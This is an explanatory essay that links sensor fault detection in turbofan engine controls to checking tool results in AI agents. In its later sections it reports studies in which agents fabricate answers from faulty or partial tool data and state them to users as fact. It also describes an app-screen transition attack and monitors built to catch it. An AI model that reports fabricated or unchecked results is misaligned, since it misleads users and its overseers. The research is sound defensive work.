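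Merrill and colleagues compared the improved algorithm with the original at the edges of the engine's operating range, using drifting sensors. The original had missed three drifts in the compressor speed sensor and raised false alarms at two operating points. When the fan speed sensor drifted at sea level, the original took two seconds to react, and by then the error was 1,333 rpm and thrust had fallen by 44.5%. The improved version reacted after 0.3 seconds, when the error was 263 rpm and thrust had changed by 1%. The two versions ran on different simulations and some flight conditions matched only approximately, but differences this large probably reflect a real improvement.

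The simulation also included errors in the model of the fuel supply. A 10% error in either the fuel valve's response or the measured fuel flow caused no false alarms. In the worst case, however, the error in measured fuel flow would make the smallest detectable fault in the compressor speed sensor about half again as large.

### The smallest faults detected on the engine

For the engine trials, a computer between the sensors and the control system added voltages to the sensor signals, which made each fault's size and timing repeatable. The engineers measured the smallest bias the algorithm detected and the slowest drift it detected within about five seconds. The results below are for 10,000 feet and Mach 0.6, near full power without the afterburner. All the faults made the sensor read too low.

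| Sensor | Limit for hard faults | Smallest bias, simulation | Smallest bias, engine | Slowest drift, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | 600 rpm | 350 rpm | 350 rpm | 125 rpm per second |
| Compressor speed | 800 rpm | 350 rpm | 350 rpm | 125 rpm per second |
| Burner pressure | 60 psi | 12.5 psi | 14 psi | 2.5 psi per second |
| Exhaust nozzle pressure | 10 psi | 3 psi | 3 psi | 0.6 psi per second |
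| Fan turbine inlet temperature | 500 °F | 150 °F | 200 °F | 100 °F per second |

According to Merrill, the algorithm detected every soft bias in less than 0.1 seconds. The bank found faults far smaller than the limits for hard faults. For burner pressure, the fault it found was about a quarter of the limit.

The close agreement between simulation and engine partly results from the test procedure. To save engine time, the engineers first tried the fault size predicted by the simulation and recorded it as the minimum if the algorithm detected it. If the algorithm missed it, they tried larger faults, but they did not usually look for smaller detectable ones. The table therefore shows that the minimum detectable fault was seldom much larger on the engine than in simulation, but it could hardly have shown that it was smaller.

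After five seconds, a drift at the slowest detectable rate produces an error of about 3 psi in the exhaust nozzle pressure, the same as the smallest detectable bias. In the temperature sensor, the error reaches 500 °F in that time, two and a half times the smallest detectable bias. At least part of this difference arises because the filters learn and correct any lasting offset in the temperature estimate, and this correction also absorbs part of a slow drift. The engineers added it because the control system needed very accurate temperature estimates to prevent overheating.

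At about half power, the engineers doubled the detection threshold to see how much performance would drop. Merrill and colleagues report that the bank then missed every fan speed bias below 600 rpm, where the check for hard faults takes over. In the simulation with the normal threshold, it had detected a bias of 300 rpm.

The threshold was also at twice its normal value when the algorithm detected the unplanned fault in the temperature sensor, so that fault was not marginal. It was the only real hardware fault in the engine trials. Merrill states that the algorithm missed none, but one detection is weak evidence of how often it would detect real faults in service.

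### Running the engine on estimates

After isolating a fault, the algorithm sets the faulty sensor's residual to zero in all its filters. The sensor's reading then no longer affects any estimate, and the filters calculate the missing value from the remaining sensors and the model. By the time the algorithm isolates a soft fault, some of the error has already entered the main filter's estimates, so the algorithm resets every filter to the state of the one that never used the faulty sensor.

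The rest of the controller needs little change. The part that reacts to current deviations always uses the estimates. The part that slowly removes lasting errors normally uses the actual readings, so when a sensor fails, the system replaces that sensor's reading with its estimate.

A rejected sensor can also return to service. *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures in Turbofan Engines* (DeLaat and Merrill, 1990) describes a check that keeps comparing the sensor's reading with its estimate. If the difference stays below a small limit for ten updates, or 0.4 seconds, the algorithm accepts the sensor again. This limit is usually a tenth of the one for hard faults. For fan speed, it is 60 rpm.

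The engineers judged accommodation by the change in thrust. During design, they had classed a fault as critical if it changed thrust by 10% or more, made a rotor turn too fast or caused a surge (a breakdown of the airflow through the compressor). For biases, thrust changes stayed well below 10% at every reported condition except 50,000 feet and Mach 1.8, where losing the exhaust nozzle pressure sensor changed thrust by 12%. The model's estimate of that pressure was off by only 2 psi, but the normal pressure there was 16.5 psi. Once a sensor is lost, the controller holds the model's estimate at the target, so any error in the model becomes an error in the engine's actual operation.

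In 18 further tests, the engineers disabled one sensor and then ran the engine through a rapid acceleration and deceleration. The average fan speed error increased by at most about 160 rpm, in an engine whose fan normally turns at 5,000 to 10,000 rpm.

The algorithm also handled multiple faults in the same run. In one sequence, the fan speed sensor failed first, then the compressor speed sensor four seconds later, and then the two pressure sensors. The algorithm identified the faults in the correct order, as it did in six other sequences. In most of these runs, the thrust change came close to the 10% limit once only two of the five sensors were left. The algorithm also handled simultaneous faults in both pressure sensors, although no filter in the bank represented that case, and the thrust measure changed by less than 7%. Probably the filter that excluded the worse of the two sensors fitted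 best, and the algorithm found the second fault after removing that sensor.

In the most demanding test, the engineers disabled all five output sensors and then ran the engine from idle to about 75% of full power and back. The engine followed the commands with little or no overshoot. A second run, under different conditions, went to full power. The controller had only the model, the measured fuel flow, nozzle area and vane positions, and the four sensors for outside and inlet conditions. The runs show that the model was accurate, but they lasted less than half a minute, so they do not establish how long an engine could safely operate this way.

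Merrill counts 11 operating points in the engine trials. The journal paper *Turbofan engine demonstration of sensor failure detection* describes them as covering a large part of a typical flight envelope, including subsonic and supersonic conditions, at medium and full power without the afterburner.

*High Reliability Engine Control Demonstrated for Aircraft Engines* describes how short-haul aircraft with duplicated controls usually handle a sensor fault. The control system switches the engine to a safety mode and requests immediate maintenance instead of replacing the lost reading with an estimate. The safety mode typically reduces engine performance severely, and the program behind the paper aimed to avoid this by checking sensors with a neural network.

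### Two sensors and a model

Aircraft in service relied less on the model. The PW2037 airliner engine and NASA's computer-controlled F-8 research aircraft both used the computed estimate only to settle disagreements between paired sensors.

A model error cannot raise a false alarm in this arrangement, because only a disagreement between the two sensors triggers one, but it can lead the system to drop the wrong sensor. If a faulty sensor reads 10 units too high, the model's estimate is closer to the healthy sensor's reading as long as the estimate is less than 5 units too high. A rough model is therefore good enough when the sensors disagree by a large amount. If both sensors develop the same error, comparing them does not reveal it.

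The PW2037 had pairs of sensors for seven quantities and computed estimates for four of them, two rotor speeds and two pressures. It calculated the low-pressure rotor's speed from the high-pressure rotor's speed, and the other three estimates from the low-pressure rotor's speed. If the engine lost the sensors for both rotors, it could not calculate either speed from the other.

An earlier digital control for the F100 also used simple estimates without a dynamic model, and it detected only hard faults. During its first flight tests on an F-15, it raised no false alarms. In a later series, pilots flew with deliberately induced faults, and the system detected and handled most of them. It missed a simulated break in the line to the burner pressure sensor, which was a hard fault. Merrill says the system could not detect soft faults because it tolerated large differences between readings and estimates.

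### Why the method worked on this engine

Merrill calls modelling the key issue for the approach. The ADIA engineers could build their model from a detailed simulation supported by the manufacturer's data and earlier engine tests, and check it against a real engine in a test cell. They could also find out where the model was less accurate, so they knew to widen the threshold during accelerations.

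The engine also had few variables. Its five sensors needed six filters, and three microprocessors of the 1980s could run these and the controller every 40 milliseconds. Handling simultaneous faults in two sensors with separate filters would have taken ten more, one for each pair. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues mention that a large chemical plant may have as many as 1,500 measured variables, which would give more than 1.1 million pairs.

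Before choosing an algorithm, the engineers defined the likely types and sizes of fault for typical sensors and worked out which were dangerous. This let them judge whether detecting an error of 3 psi was good enough. Software tools have no general threshold for a dangerous error, because whether a count that is 5% too high does harm depends on the task.

A filter bank that only picks the best of its stored explanations cannot recognise a new kind of fault, an ability Venkatasubramanian and colleagues want in a diagnostic system. All five fault hypotheses in the ADIA bank were sensor faults. Damage to the engine itself could make one of them fit better than "no fault", just as damaged insulation on the tank looks like a faulty heat meter. The algorithm would then replace a correct reading with an estimate from a model that no longer matched the engine.

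## How tool results go wrong and how often agents notice

The F100 engineers knew which sensor faults to expect and roughly how large they would be. An AI agent's tools fail in more varied ways, but some common tool faults develop over time much as spikes, biases, drifts and stuck-at faults do in sensors. This is only an analogy, and researchers who study tool faults generally do not draw it. They tend to sort faults by whether the tool reports an error.

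### Tool faults that resemble sensor faults

| Sensor fault | Similar tool fault | Result of calling the tool again |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at | Stale cache | The same old value until the stored copy expires |
| Bias | Wrong unit | The same error |
| Drift | Ageing search index | An error that grows over weeks |
| Spike | One corrupted return | The correct value |

A cache stores earlier results so that a program can reuse them. According to *ToolCaching* (2026), the result of an encyclopedia query may stay valid for weeks, while financial data may expire in seconds. A cache that keeps a result too long returns an outdated value, like a thermometer stuck at an old reading.

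*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a probable case. OpenAI's search gave outdated answers to about 60% of follow-up questions about pages that had changed, even though it fetched the new version while answering. Outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than updated ones, as if the model had not read the new page. The researchers suggest that the search tool answers from a stored copy and that the fetch only refreshes this copy for the next question, but they could not see inside the tool to check.

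A healthy database normally returns the same result for the same query, so counting identical readings does not work here. A tester can instead use active diagnosis, changing a page to see whether the result changes.

Most unit errors multiply the value, which corresponds to a gain fault. If an agent reads a length in feet as metres, for example, the value is 3.3 times too large. A unit error can also produce a constant bias, as when an agent reads temperatures in kelvin as degrees Celsius and every value is 273 degrees too high.

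A search index that stops receiving new documents misses a few more each week, so its counts drift further from the true values. A CUSUM test could detect this drift only with many comparable results. An agent that searches once doesn't have these, though the operator of a harness that records thousands of calls might.

### Tool faults without a close sensor counterpart

Unlike a thermometer, which always measures temperature, a tool returns different things depending on the request. It can therefore return a correct result for a different request, as the people-search service did when it ignored the malformed company size. Li and colleagues also searched that service for vice presidents under two spellings. The vendor's term, "vp", matched 28,417 records, and "vice_president" matched none. An empty result looks the same whether no such people exist or the server did not recognise the term.

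An agent can also search for something other than what the user requested. Another service's documentation described a car's condition as "used or new", but the server also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts and received plausible results. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their check compares the results with and without a filter, so it cannot detect a valid filter that does not match the user's request.

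Software can also pass on an error message as if it were data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran a nightly job to summarise the user's notes. A logging mistake filled the job's cache with HTTP 400 error messages. The language model at the next step turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. A range check would usually catch a sensor's error code, but a language model receives an error message as text, just like its other input.

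### Early tests with a broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) divides the handling of tool errors into failure detection, fault assignment and recovery planning. These correspond closely to what control engineers call detection, isolation and accommodation, although the paper does not use those terms. It also ignores errors too small to affect the task. When an object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, the error matters only if the task involves the tomato.

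In one study, researchers gave five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5) 300 arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47 percentage points below the best result without a calculator.

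A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

The models found it easier to judge an output than to correct it. Without a warning, GPT-4 correctly accepted or rejected 92% of an equal mix of right and wrong outputs, and Command-R 62%. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs too. The larger models could detect most errors even on problems they could not solve. Knowing only the right sign or last digit can be enough to reject a number.

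However, the models rejected outputs more often when more characters differed from the correct answer, and numerical distance, which a numerical residual would measure, mattered much less. For example, 119 differs from 123 by two characters, while −123 differs by only one. The rejection rate dropped sharply for correct answers above a million.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could detect errors that arose naturally in a simulated household robot. The models judged the outputs of the robot's object detector and action planner. With the best prompts, they reached F1 scores of 60 to 69 out of 100. Missed errors and false alarms both lower the F1 score.

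### Error messages and plausible wrong values

Agents usually have to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task, without anyone asking them to judge a particular result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested this with 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as travel booking and share trading. In each faulted run, one tool call failed in one of four ways. Three of these produced an error message (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter). The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20 to 60% off or a list with one item missing.

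The study covered 1,920 runs on six models, in three pairs of a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. A separate language model read what the agent wrote after the tool result and judged whether the agent had treated that result as a problem.

| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
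|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The three explicit errors had almost the same rate, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel rather than to the content of a result.

In control engineering terms, an unaided agent resembles a test that misses 41% of silent faults and raises a false alarm on 27% of healthy results. Some of the apparent detections are probably false alarms that coincided with a fault. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the faulted runs even without the fault, the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the rest. The rates are approximate because the judging model agreed with a human on 86% of a sample, and an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

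In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A faulty tool returns either an explicit error or wrong content, on either the first call or every call. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed with a standard prompt and with a prompt that warned about tool failures.

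| Fault | Sonnet 4.6, standard | Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Explicit error, first call | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Explicit error, every call | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Wrong content, first call | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong content, every call | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

When only the first call returns a wrong result, an agent can recover by calling the tool again, so a low score in that case mostly means the agent didn't notice the error. The wrong content was often recognisable, since the types of corruption include physically impossible values, internal contradictions and answers unrelated to the request.

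Across all nine models, warned agents' recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for wrong content than for explicit errors. The gap was 54 points for faults in the first call and 21 points for lasting faults. It was smaller for lasting faults mainly because agents also recovered from only 38% of lasting explicit errors.

Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults. These figures come from a line fitted to six models from different developers, so they are weak evidence for the exact ratio.

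### Wrong answers that reach the user

Kraishan found that silent corruption hardly changed the final state of the simulated environment. Runs with corruption ended in the same state as a fault-free run in 60% of cases, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state in 63%. But this measure covers only what the agent did to the environment, so it can miss an agent that reads a wrong value and reports it to the user.

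In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded agents' answers on 30 tasks that used real files and databases and a local web server, under nine types of fault. They counted an answer as fabrication if it was wrong or unsupported and the agent stated it as fact. In 2,100 faulted runs, the fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

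The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of its data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. In one case an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication, and in 78.1% the agent admitted failure or gave no answer. The partial-data figure is probably too low, because the fault did not change the result in about a quarter of the runs where it fired.

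To check that the content of the tool result caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the tool call the same and varied only what it returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and an explicit refusal in 16.0%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, so fabrication seldom followed many failed attempts to recover.

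Empty results caused similar errors in the experiments of Li and colleagues, which used twelve models from eight families. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with no records because it had used a word the server did not recognise. It tried another value in 11 of these runs, but none worked. In 41% of the cases it told the user that no such records existed, although it often added a caution. In another 12% it invented a figure.

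Wu studied 22 such failures over about eight weeks in a single assistant in everyday use, which ran mainly on a Qwen3 model. Each failure stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system denied access. The diagnostic programs lacked the same permission and returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd. More than 4,000 automated tests had passed during most of the incidents. The study includes only failures that the automated checks had missed for some time, so it does not measure how well such checks work in general. Wu, who built and ran the assistant, classified the incidents with the help of an AI model and without independent reviewers.

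### Prompts, reasoning and mandatory checks

Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants telling them to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. This made no real difference to how often they noticed silent faults, which was 60.6% without the line and 59.6% with it.

The warning in ToolMaze worked better, but it was also more specific. It told agents to consider whether fields were missing and whether values were reasonable, and to stop and report the problem if they could not complete a step. Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to stop, because stopping counts as success when a tool has failed permanently and no alternative exists.

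Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data. An agent can apply the instruction only if it notices that rows are missing.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the models they were paired with, although they changed their next action more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, and three pairs of models are too few for a general conclusion. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The results do not contradict each other, because the studies measure different outcomes and only Kraishan's compares different models. Reasoning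 before each action may help an agent avoid a wrong final answer even if models trained for longer reasoning comment on fewer odd results.

The best results come from an experiment that required a check. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and corrupted at most one tool result in each run. Under mandatory reflection, the agent had to reconsider its work before giving a final answer. Under the two optional policies, it could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result or could test the result with a different calculation.

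| Policy | Haiku 4.5, correct | Sonnet 5, correct | Runs with a check, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% | 81.5% | |
| Mandatory reflection | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% | 69% |
| Optional different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% | 75% |

The check column includes informal checks, such as repeating a calculation. Under the optional policies, agents were right in nearly all the runs where they checked, but in only about 40% of the runs where they did not. They may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see, so these figures do not prove that more checking would have fixed the remaining errors.

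With mandatory reflection, each model wrongly distrusted a good tool output in one of 31 fault-free runs (3.2%), which did not reduce accuracy. The optional policies caused no false alarms.

In one run, Sonnet 5 called a tool to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. It calculated 16 itself and rejected the tool's result. In control engineering terms, 16 was the expected reading and the residual was 1.6, although the paper does not describe it that way. The model caught the error because it could do the arithmetic without the tool, and most of the problems were easy enough for that. Repeating a call also returned the correct value, as happened in 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with mandatory reflection. Neither calculating the answer nor repeating the call would help an agent that needs a count from a database with a lasting fault.

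### What a separate residual could add

Agents respond to error messages more than to content, so a residual that the harness computes from the content could catch faults they miss. The harness would have to compute it for every result. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviewed the agent's steps after an error appeared and also checked the agent's final answer. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. No error appeared in most of the partial-data runs, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324.

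The check also needs a reference that does not depend on the faulty result. The monitor's code compared the numbers in the final answer with the tools' outputs. A total of $32,000 agrees with the rows the tool returned, so it passes a check against them. An expected row count, or a total from another source, could have revealed the error.

Newer models do not remove this need. Dip and colleagues, who found silent faults in 11 of 15 public APIs, also tested three GPT-5.6 models on tasks where a catalog returned a plausible but wrong count. Without any safeguard, Luna reported a wrong count in 59.0% of faulted runs, Terra in 62.3% and Sol in 89.4%, although Sol was the most accurate on fault-free tasks, answering 98.6% correctly. Closer reading would have revealed many of the faults in ToolMaze, but not these. To detect them, an agent or its harness needs further queries or a prediction precise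 enough to rule out the wrong count.

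## Predicting a tool's result before reading it

A harness can check a tool's result much as a Kalman filter checks a thermometer reading. The harness obtains a prediction before the result arrives and passes the result to the agent only if the difference between them is within the prediction's uncertainty. The prediction can come from the agent's own language model, a separate model or ordinary code. A model that predicts what an agent will observe after an action is called a world model.

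The procedure has five steps:

1. The harness records the call and what the agent knew before making it, including earlier results.
2. The predictor forecasts the result and estimates how uncertain the forecast is.
3. The harness runs the tool but does not yet show the result to the agent.
4. It computes a residual that measures how far the result is from the forecast.
5. It compares the residual with a limit, then either passes the result on or flags it.

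Suppose an agent has read that a shop earned $41,000 in January and $43,000 in February, and predicts $45,000 for March with a standard deviation of $5,000. If the tool returns $31,000, the result is 2.8 standard deviations below the forecast, and a 99% gate flags it. The shop may have had a bad month, so the alarm is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a fault.

The model has to forecast the result before reading it, for the same reason that a filter tests a reading before using it. Reading a wrong number can change the model's idea of what is reasonable, as happened with the broken calculator. This may be why Kraishan's instruction to check each result made no difference, since the agents judged each result only after reading it.

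### Measuring the difference between two texts

Subtracting the predicted result from the actual one works for revenue figures but not for a web page or a list of files. A harness has at least four ways to compute a residual for results that can't be subtracted.

| Residual | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 if the texts are identical, otherwise 1 | A harmless difference, such as a timestamp, raises an alarm |
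| Scaled difference | (returned − predicted) / standard deviation, for each numeric field | Ignores words and labels |
| Embedding distance | 1 − cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors | A small but important change may barely affect it |
| Surprisal | −(1/n) log P(result \| history, call) | A short false field in a long result changes the average little |

An embedding is a list of numbers a model computes from a text or image, so that similar items get similar lists. In the formula for surprisal, n is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) in the result.

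*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) includes an example that shows why the choice of comparison matters. An agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the tool returns Store A with the same amount. The scaled difference in revenue is zero, and the embeddings of the two answers are probably close together. An exact-match check would reveal the error if the predictor had predicted the right store.

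Results with many numeric fields need a wider gate for each field. If a healthy record has 20 independent fields and each has a 1% chance of falling outside its gate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. To lower that chance to 1%, the harness would have to widen each gate from 2.6 to about 3.5 standard deviations.

Surprisal does not need a single best guess. The predictor assigns a probability to whatever text comes back, so the score already takes its uncertainty into account. For one number y and a Gaussian forecast with variance S, the surprisal is

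−log p(y) = ν²/(2S) + ½ log(2πS)

where ν is the difference between the number and the forecast. The first term is half the normalised innovation squared (NIS) of a Kalman filter. The second term depends only on the forecast's uncertainty. As a result, a random order number has high surprisal even when the tool is working, because nobody could have predicted it.

A harness can correct for this by subtracting the predictor's entropy, which is the average surprisal of results drawn from its own predicted distribution. In the Gaussian case, the difference is (NIS − 1)/2, which averages zero for a healthy tool. For text, the harness could estimate the entropy by sampling several results from the predictor and averaging their surprisal.

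Another option is to have a language model judge whether the forecast and the result agree. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward based on embedding similarity, but measured the accuracy of the predictions with a second model that gave a yes-or-no verdict. A judge can ignore harmless differences in wording, but it can also make mistakes.

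### How often a predictor gets the output exactly right

*OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on how predictable tool results are, although its aim was to speed up reinforcement learning rather than to detect faults. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many thousands of times and spends much of that time waiting for tools. The agent in this study worked in a computer terminal. While each command ran, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) predicted the output, and the agent began its next step as if the prediction were right. The system kept this work only if the real output matched the prediction exactly.

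Of 47,762 attempted predictions, 66.4% matched the tool's result, 30.5% did not, and 3.1% were not ready when the command finished. An alarm that fired whenever a prediction and result differed at all would have gone off for about 31% of the completed predictions, even though the researchers had introduced no faults. At about 12 calls per task, that is between three and four false alarms per task.

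An alarm raised whenever a result differs from the predicted text would catch almost every wrong result, since a fault would rarely produce exactly that text. But if 1 result in 100 were faulty, 1,000 completed predictions would give at most 10 true alarms and about 310 false ones.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the command.

| Command | Purpose | Exact matches, % of attempts | Mismatches, % of completed predictions |
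|---|---|---|---|
| echo | Prints or saves a given text | 98.4 | 2 |
| mkdir | Creates a folder | 96.7 | 3 |
| cat | Shows a file's contents | 80.0 | 17 |
| sqlite3 | Queries a database | 78.9 | 16 |
| python3 | Runs a program | 48.5 | 48 |
| ls | Lists files | 39.4 | 60 |
| date | Shows the date and time | 0.2 | Nearly 100 |

The result of creating a folder is easy to predict because there is normally no output. The predictor could often copy a file's contents from the history, because the agent had written or read the file earlier in the task. A harness could use the rate of exact matches for each command to decide which commands to test this way. A mismatch after mkdir is unusual enough to investigate. An exact match is not a useful test for date, so the harness could instead compare the returned time with its own clock and allow a difference of a few seconds.

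Larger predictors made fewer mistakes. The model with 8 billion parameters reduced mismatches to 22.5% of attempts, or about a quarter of completed predictions. It was slower, so more commands finished before it did, and it saved no more time. The delay would matter less in fault detection, because the harness can wait for the prediction. Sampling eight predictions for each command and accepting a match with any of them raised the share of attempts with a match by only 2.6 percentage points, partly because many of the eight were identical.

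A predictor also becomes outdated. When Montgomery and colleagues stopped training one after step 100 of the agent's own training, its match rate fell 4.8 percentage points behind an updated predictor by step 200 and 9.1 points behind by step 500, because the agent had improved and was making different calls. Regular retraining fixes this but can hide a lasting fault in a tool, because the predictor learns to predict the faulty results, much as an observer absorbs a constant sensor bias.

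### Surprisal with and without the history

Checking whether a tool's result exactly matches the prediction cannot distinguish a harmless difference from a contradiction. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether surprisal can. In their simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, an agent looks up an order partway through a conversation. They replaced the correct order record with an error message, a record with a false payment ID, or a record with a false but permitted order status.

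The language model Qwen3-8B then scored each result twice:

S₀ = surprisal given only the tool's schema

S₁ = surprisal given the schema, the user's request and all earlier steps

G = S₁ − S₀

Because the schema formally describes the tool, S₀ is closest to a range check, while S₁ is closer to analytical redundancy. The history normally makes a result easier to predict, and G was negative for all 53 correct records. A result that contradicts the history should raise G towards zero.

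The table shows how often each score was higher for the altered result than for the correct one in the same task.

| Altered result | S₀ higher | G higher |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| False payment ID | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

The schema alone was enough to recognise an error message, but it gave no useful signal for either false field. With the history added, surprisal worked as a fault check on the payment ID when an earlier tool result had already shown the correct ID. This was the case in 31 of those 37 tasks, and G rose in 30 of them. In the other six, the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details, and G did not rise.

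The order status was harder to check because the user had described it only in ordinary language, so spotting the contradiction required understanding what the user meant. Performance was close to chance. A stronger model might draw the necessary inference, but the study used only Qwen3-8B for scoring.

A harness that relied on surprisal would have caught the false payment ID but missed the false order status, which had more effect on the agent. Among tasks where the model was not already almost certain of its next action, the false order status changed the most likely action in 6 of 20, while the false payment ID changed it in none of 16.

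Xu and colleagues compared every altered result with the correct result for the same task, but a working agent would not have the correct result. Their figures show which way the scores moved but give no alarm limit or false alarm rate. Averaging surprisal over tokens may make a limit hard to find. If a false ID adds 10 units of surprisal to a record of 200 tokens, the average rises by only 0.05, and healthy records may differ by more than that. Scoring each field separately would avoid this dilution.

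### Predicting the next screen

Some agents operate apps by tapping on the screen, so the result of each action is an image. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for these agents. In one attack it considers, a login screen appears after the agent taps "View order". The same screen would be normal after a tap on "Sign in", so a checker cannot detect the attack from the screen alone.

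Their world model takes the current screen and the action and predicts the embedding of the next screen. The researchers trained it on 1.85 million real screen changes without labelling any as safe or unsafe. The residual is 1 minus the cosine between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the screen that appears. Unlike most work on agents, the paper uses "residual" in the control engineering sense.

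One test checked whether the model had done more than memorise past cases. It ranked about 100 candidate screens by how close they were to the model's prediction. The correct screen came first 68.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a memorisation method that found the most similar past screen change and reused its outcome.

In the main test, 222 login screens each appeared once after a normal action and once after an unrelated one. The residual was larger for the wrong transition in 219 of the 222 pairs. The AUC was 0.987, so a randomly chosen wrong transition scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 98.7% of the time. A detector that used only the final screen would have an AUC of 0.5. The wrong transitions used screens from unrelated recordings, so most of the errors were probably large. The test is weaker evidence that the method can detect a screen that is correct except for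 one false number.

Even healthy screens had an average residual of about 0.38, since the average cosine between prediction and reality was 0.62. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an operator would still have to choose a limit and measure how often healthy screens exceed it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the size of the residual did not distinguish attacks from harmless unexpected screens. The AUC for this comparison fell to 0.513, close to chance. They then used labelled examples to train a simple classifier on the direction of the residual, and it reached 0.953. This resembles Beard's detection filters, in which the direction of the error signal identifies the faulty component, although the paper does not make that comparison.

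High accuracy in this test did not require predicting the result in advance. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.995 and 0.988 when they saw the old screen, the action and the new screen together and were asked whether the change made sense. The world model's advantage is speed. It takes 17 milliseconds per check on one graphics processor, so it can check every step. Models that generated a full picture or description of the expected screen needed a separate judge, and the best of them scored 0.885.

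### When a mismatch means that the model is wrong

Some agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, already routinely predict the result of a move and compare it with what happens. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the agent writes a Python program that simulates the game and plans a series of moves in the simulation. Another program then carries out the moves in the real game, compares the predicted screen with the real one after each move, and stops at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games.

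*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a similar rule. When a prediction is wrong, the agent stops its plan, collects a few related examples, and repairs its program until the program reproduces everything observed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% without the system and 78.40% with it, on a measure that compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number humans need. Other parts of the system contributed to this gain. For example, removing the part that directs exploration lowered the score by about 20 percentage points.

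Exact matching works here because the games are deterministic and the agent's model can become exact. The screen is never wrong, so every mismatch comes from an error in the model, and both systems respond by changing the model. This response is closer to an observer correcting its estimate than to fault detection.

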